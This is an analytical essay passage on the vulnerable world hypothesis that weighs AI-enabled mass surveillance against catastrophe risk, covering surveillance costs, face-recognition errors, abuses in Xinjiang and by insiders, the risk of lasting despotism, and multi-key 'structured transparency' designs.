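Nielsen mentions Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, as an example of the harm one person can do today. Breivik had rented a farm, so his purchase of several tons of fertilizer looked normal. Norwegian customs had also given the security service his name because he had bought chemicals from a Polish company. But his was one of dozens of names, and the service did not follow it up. A freedom tag would have shown him building the bomb, which took weeks. It would give much less warning of a weapon that someone could assemble in minutes.

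Policing would therefore be most reliable where the attacker needs something rare, such as enriched uranium or a particular piece of DNA. Inspectors could then monitor the material, as DNA companies do when they screen orders, without monitoring everyone. The full Panopticon becomes necessary when the ingredients are widely available, which is also when it would be hardest to make work.

### How much cheaper AI has made surveillance

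Surveillance used to require huge numbers of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had many informants and about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million citizens, or one for every 180. At that ratio, watching 8 billion people would take about 45 million full-time staff.

AI can now do much of the watching at close to Bostrom's price. In 2025 the cheapest commercial models that could interpret video charged about 10 cents per million tokens, the units of data they process. A second of low-resolution video with sound came to about 100 tokens. Analyzing a person's sixteen waking hours would therefore take about 5.8 million tokens and cost 58 cents a day, or about $210 a year. Analyzing every other second would halve that. These figures exclude the cost of the tags, the data connections and the officers, and a cheap model might miss a great deal.

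AI has also become very good at recognizing faces. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the share of searches that failed to find a matching photograph fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3 million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. At that error rate, scanning everyone on Earth once a day would still produce more than 25,000 false alerts a day.

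The same American institute found in 2019 that many face recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a video of a shoplifter.

Matching faces is also much easier than inferring what someone intends to do, which a freedom tag would have to do. Face-matching software compares a face with a photograph of a known person, and developers can train it on millions of examples. They have very few examples of people preparing mass murder.

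Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang acted on such inferences. Human Rights Watch reports that their data platform treated heavy electricity use and avoiding the front door as suspicious. According to leaked government documents, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps. Human review did little to protect those flagged, because the officials wanted to detain people on a large scale.

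Individual employees misuse surveillance too, and some cases may go undetected. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) reported 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade, several by employees who spied on their partners. A police chief in Kansas used license-plate cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend more than 200 times.

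### The risk of lasting despotism

Bostrom mostly leaves the risk of despotism aside because it is already well known, but that risk affects whether policing is better than the disaster it would prevent. A catastrophe that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave most people alive and able to rebuild. But a world despotism that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes permanently ruining humanity's potential.

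Suppose that surveillance would cut the chance of devastation in a vulnerable world from 90 to 30 percent, but would bring a 10 percent chance of lasting despotism whether or not the world was vulnerable. If the two outcomes were equally bad, surveillance would be worthwhile only if the vulnerable world hypothesis had more than about a 17 percent chance of being true (0.1 divided by 0.6). If despotism were three times as bad, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone who takes the hypothesis seriously could reasonably reject the Panopticon.

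Intense surveillance has not always kept a regime in power. The Stasi could not save the East German government in 1989, when mass protests spread and the security forces did not crush them. AI might remove that restraint. Bostrom imagines rulers with an AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace human workers. Such rulers could kill much of the population without threatening their own rule. He adds that they might have less reason to do so, because their power would already be safe and the economy could support everyone.

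World government would add what Bostrom calls a single point of failure. Suppose any government has a 20 percent chance of becoming a lasting despotism within a century. With ten independent governments, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent, but the chance that all of them do is only about one in 10 million. With one world government, both chances are 20 percent. Fewer people might live under despotism in the first few centuries, but if it came, everyone would have nowhere to flee and no better-run country to learn from. *d/acc* makes the related objection that the central authority is often itself the source of risk.

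Hobson and Corry, who study international security, ask who would decide what "humanity" needs. They fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat passes, but the possibility of a black ball never goes away. Bostrom gives some support to their first concern when he writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose stabilization on everyone else.

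### Insiders, rebels and inventors

Some of the people running the system could belong to the apocalyptic residual. At Bostrom's rate, a staff of 4 million would include four such people on average, and the chance of at least one would be 98 percent. Screening that kept out 99 percent of them would lower that chance to 4 percent, though it would be higher if plotters tried especially hard to get these jobs. An insider might learn both the recipe and the system's blind spots. Sending each clip to two randomly chosen officers would make it very hard for an insider to protect a particular plot, but the insider could still use what they had learned.

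Surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy the world. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims and followers, and that expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression produces more attackers, who prompt more repression. If surveillance made the apocalyptic residual ten times as large, it would have to stop 90 percent of attacks just to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

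Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy. Still, Ćirković's proposal to oppose totalitarian movements and help radicalized people change their minds would be worthwhile even if the effect is small.

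Bostrom worries that constant recording would make people guarded and conventional if anything they said might one day ruin their careers. A majority could also impose its views on people who are now protected by anonymity. New scientific ideas often look foolish or offensive at first, so a more cautious society might invent fewer protective technologies as well as fewer dangerous ones. Supporters of recording can answer that less crime would let people trust strangers more and try new ways of living and working together. Which effect would be larger probably depends on who could see the recordings.

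### Surveillance with built-in limits

Bostrom's answer to these dangers is "structured transparency". Several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, an officer checking a possible bomb might see the wearer's hands and the objects on the table, but not see the wearer's face or hear the rest of the conversation.

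Choosing how many permissions to require involves a trade-off. Suppose five groups hold keys, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt and a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency.

| Keys required | Chance that corrupt groups could misuse the system | Chance that refusals block it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Practically zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
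| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Requiring three keys looks best here, but only because the groups in the example act independently. A government that could threaten or replace all five groups could collect every key at once. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

Nielsen proposes a similar goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". It would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people liberties at least as good as they have now, including much of their privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strongly guaranteed, by mathematical proof where possible and by strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He calls Bostrom's Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are other ways out, but thinks the idea shouldn't be dismissed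 reflexively.

He is hopeful because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done much less harm to individuals than he would have expected, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. He also points out that most surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition and serve the people who run them, so designers have hardly tried to do better.

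But the comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because Apple has to obey courts and can lose customers to competitors, whereas nobody could switch to a different freedom tag. Nielsen observes that surveillance tends toward monopoly, so competition would be hard to provide. He also mentions the messaging app Signal as an example of putting users first, but Signal does so largely by collecting as little information as possible, which a system for catching plotters could not do. His notes do not offer a design that solves these problems.

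Another compromise is to build the system but keep most of it switched off until a black ball appears. This would allow the fast response Bostrom calls for and spare people most of the daily intrusion. He admits that it would still be "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that compulsory home cameras, even if used only with a warrant for many years, would be hard to dismantle if bad leaders took over. He replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous attempt during a crisis. This is plausible if such an attempt is likely anyway, but otherwise building early only creates the danger sooner.

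A standby system would also miss an attack by someone who kept the recipe secret, because nobody would know to switch it on. If the government did find out, but publishing the reason would spread the recipe, it would have to ask for emergency powers without explaining why, and the public could not tell a real black ball from an invented one. Independent scientists with security clearance could check the claim, as long as the government did not choose them all.
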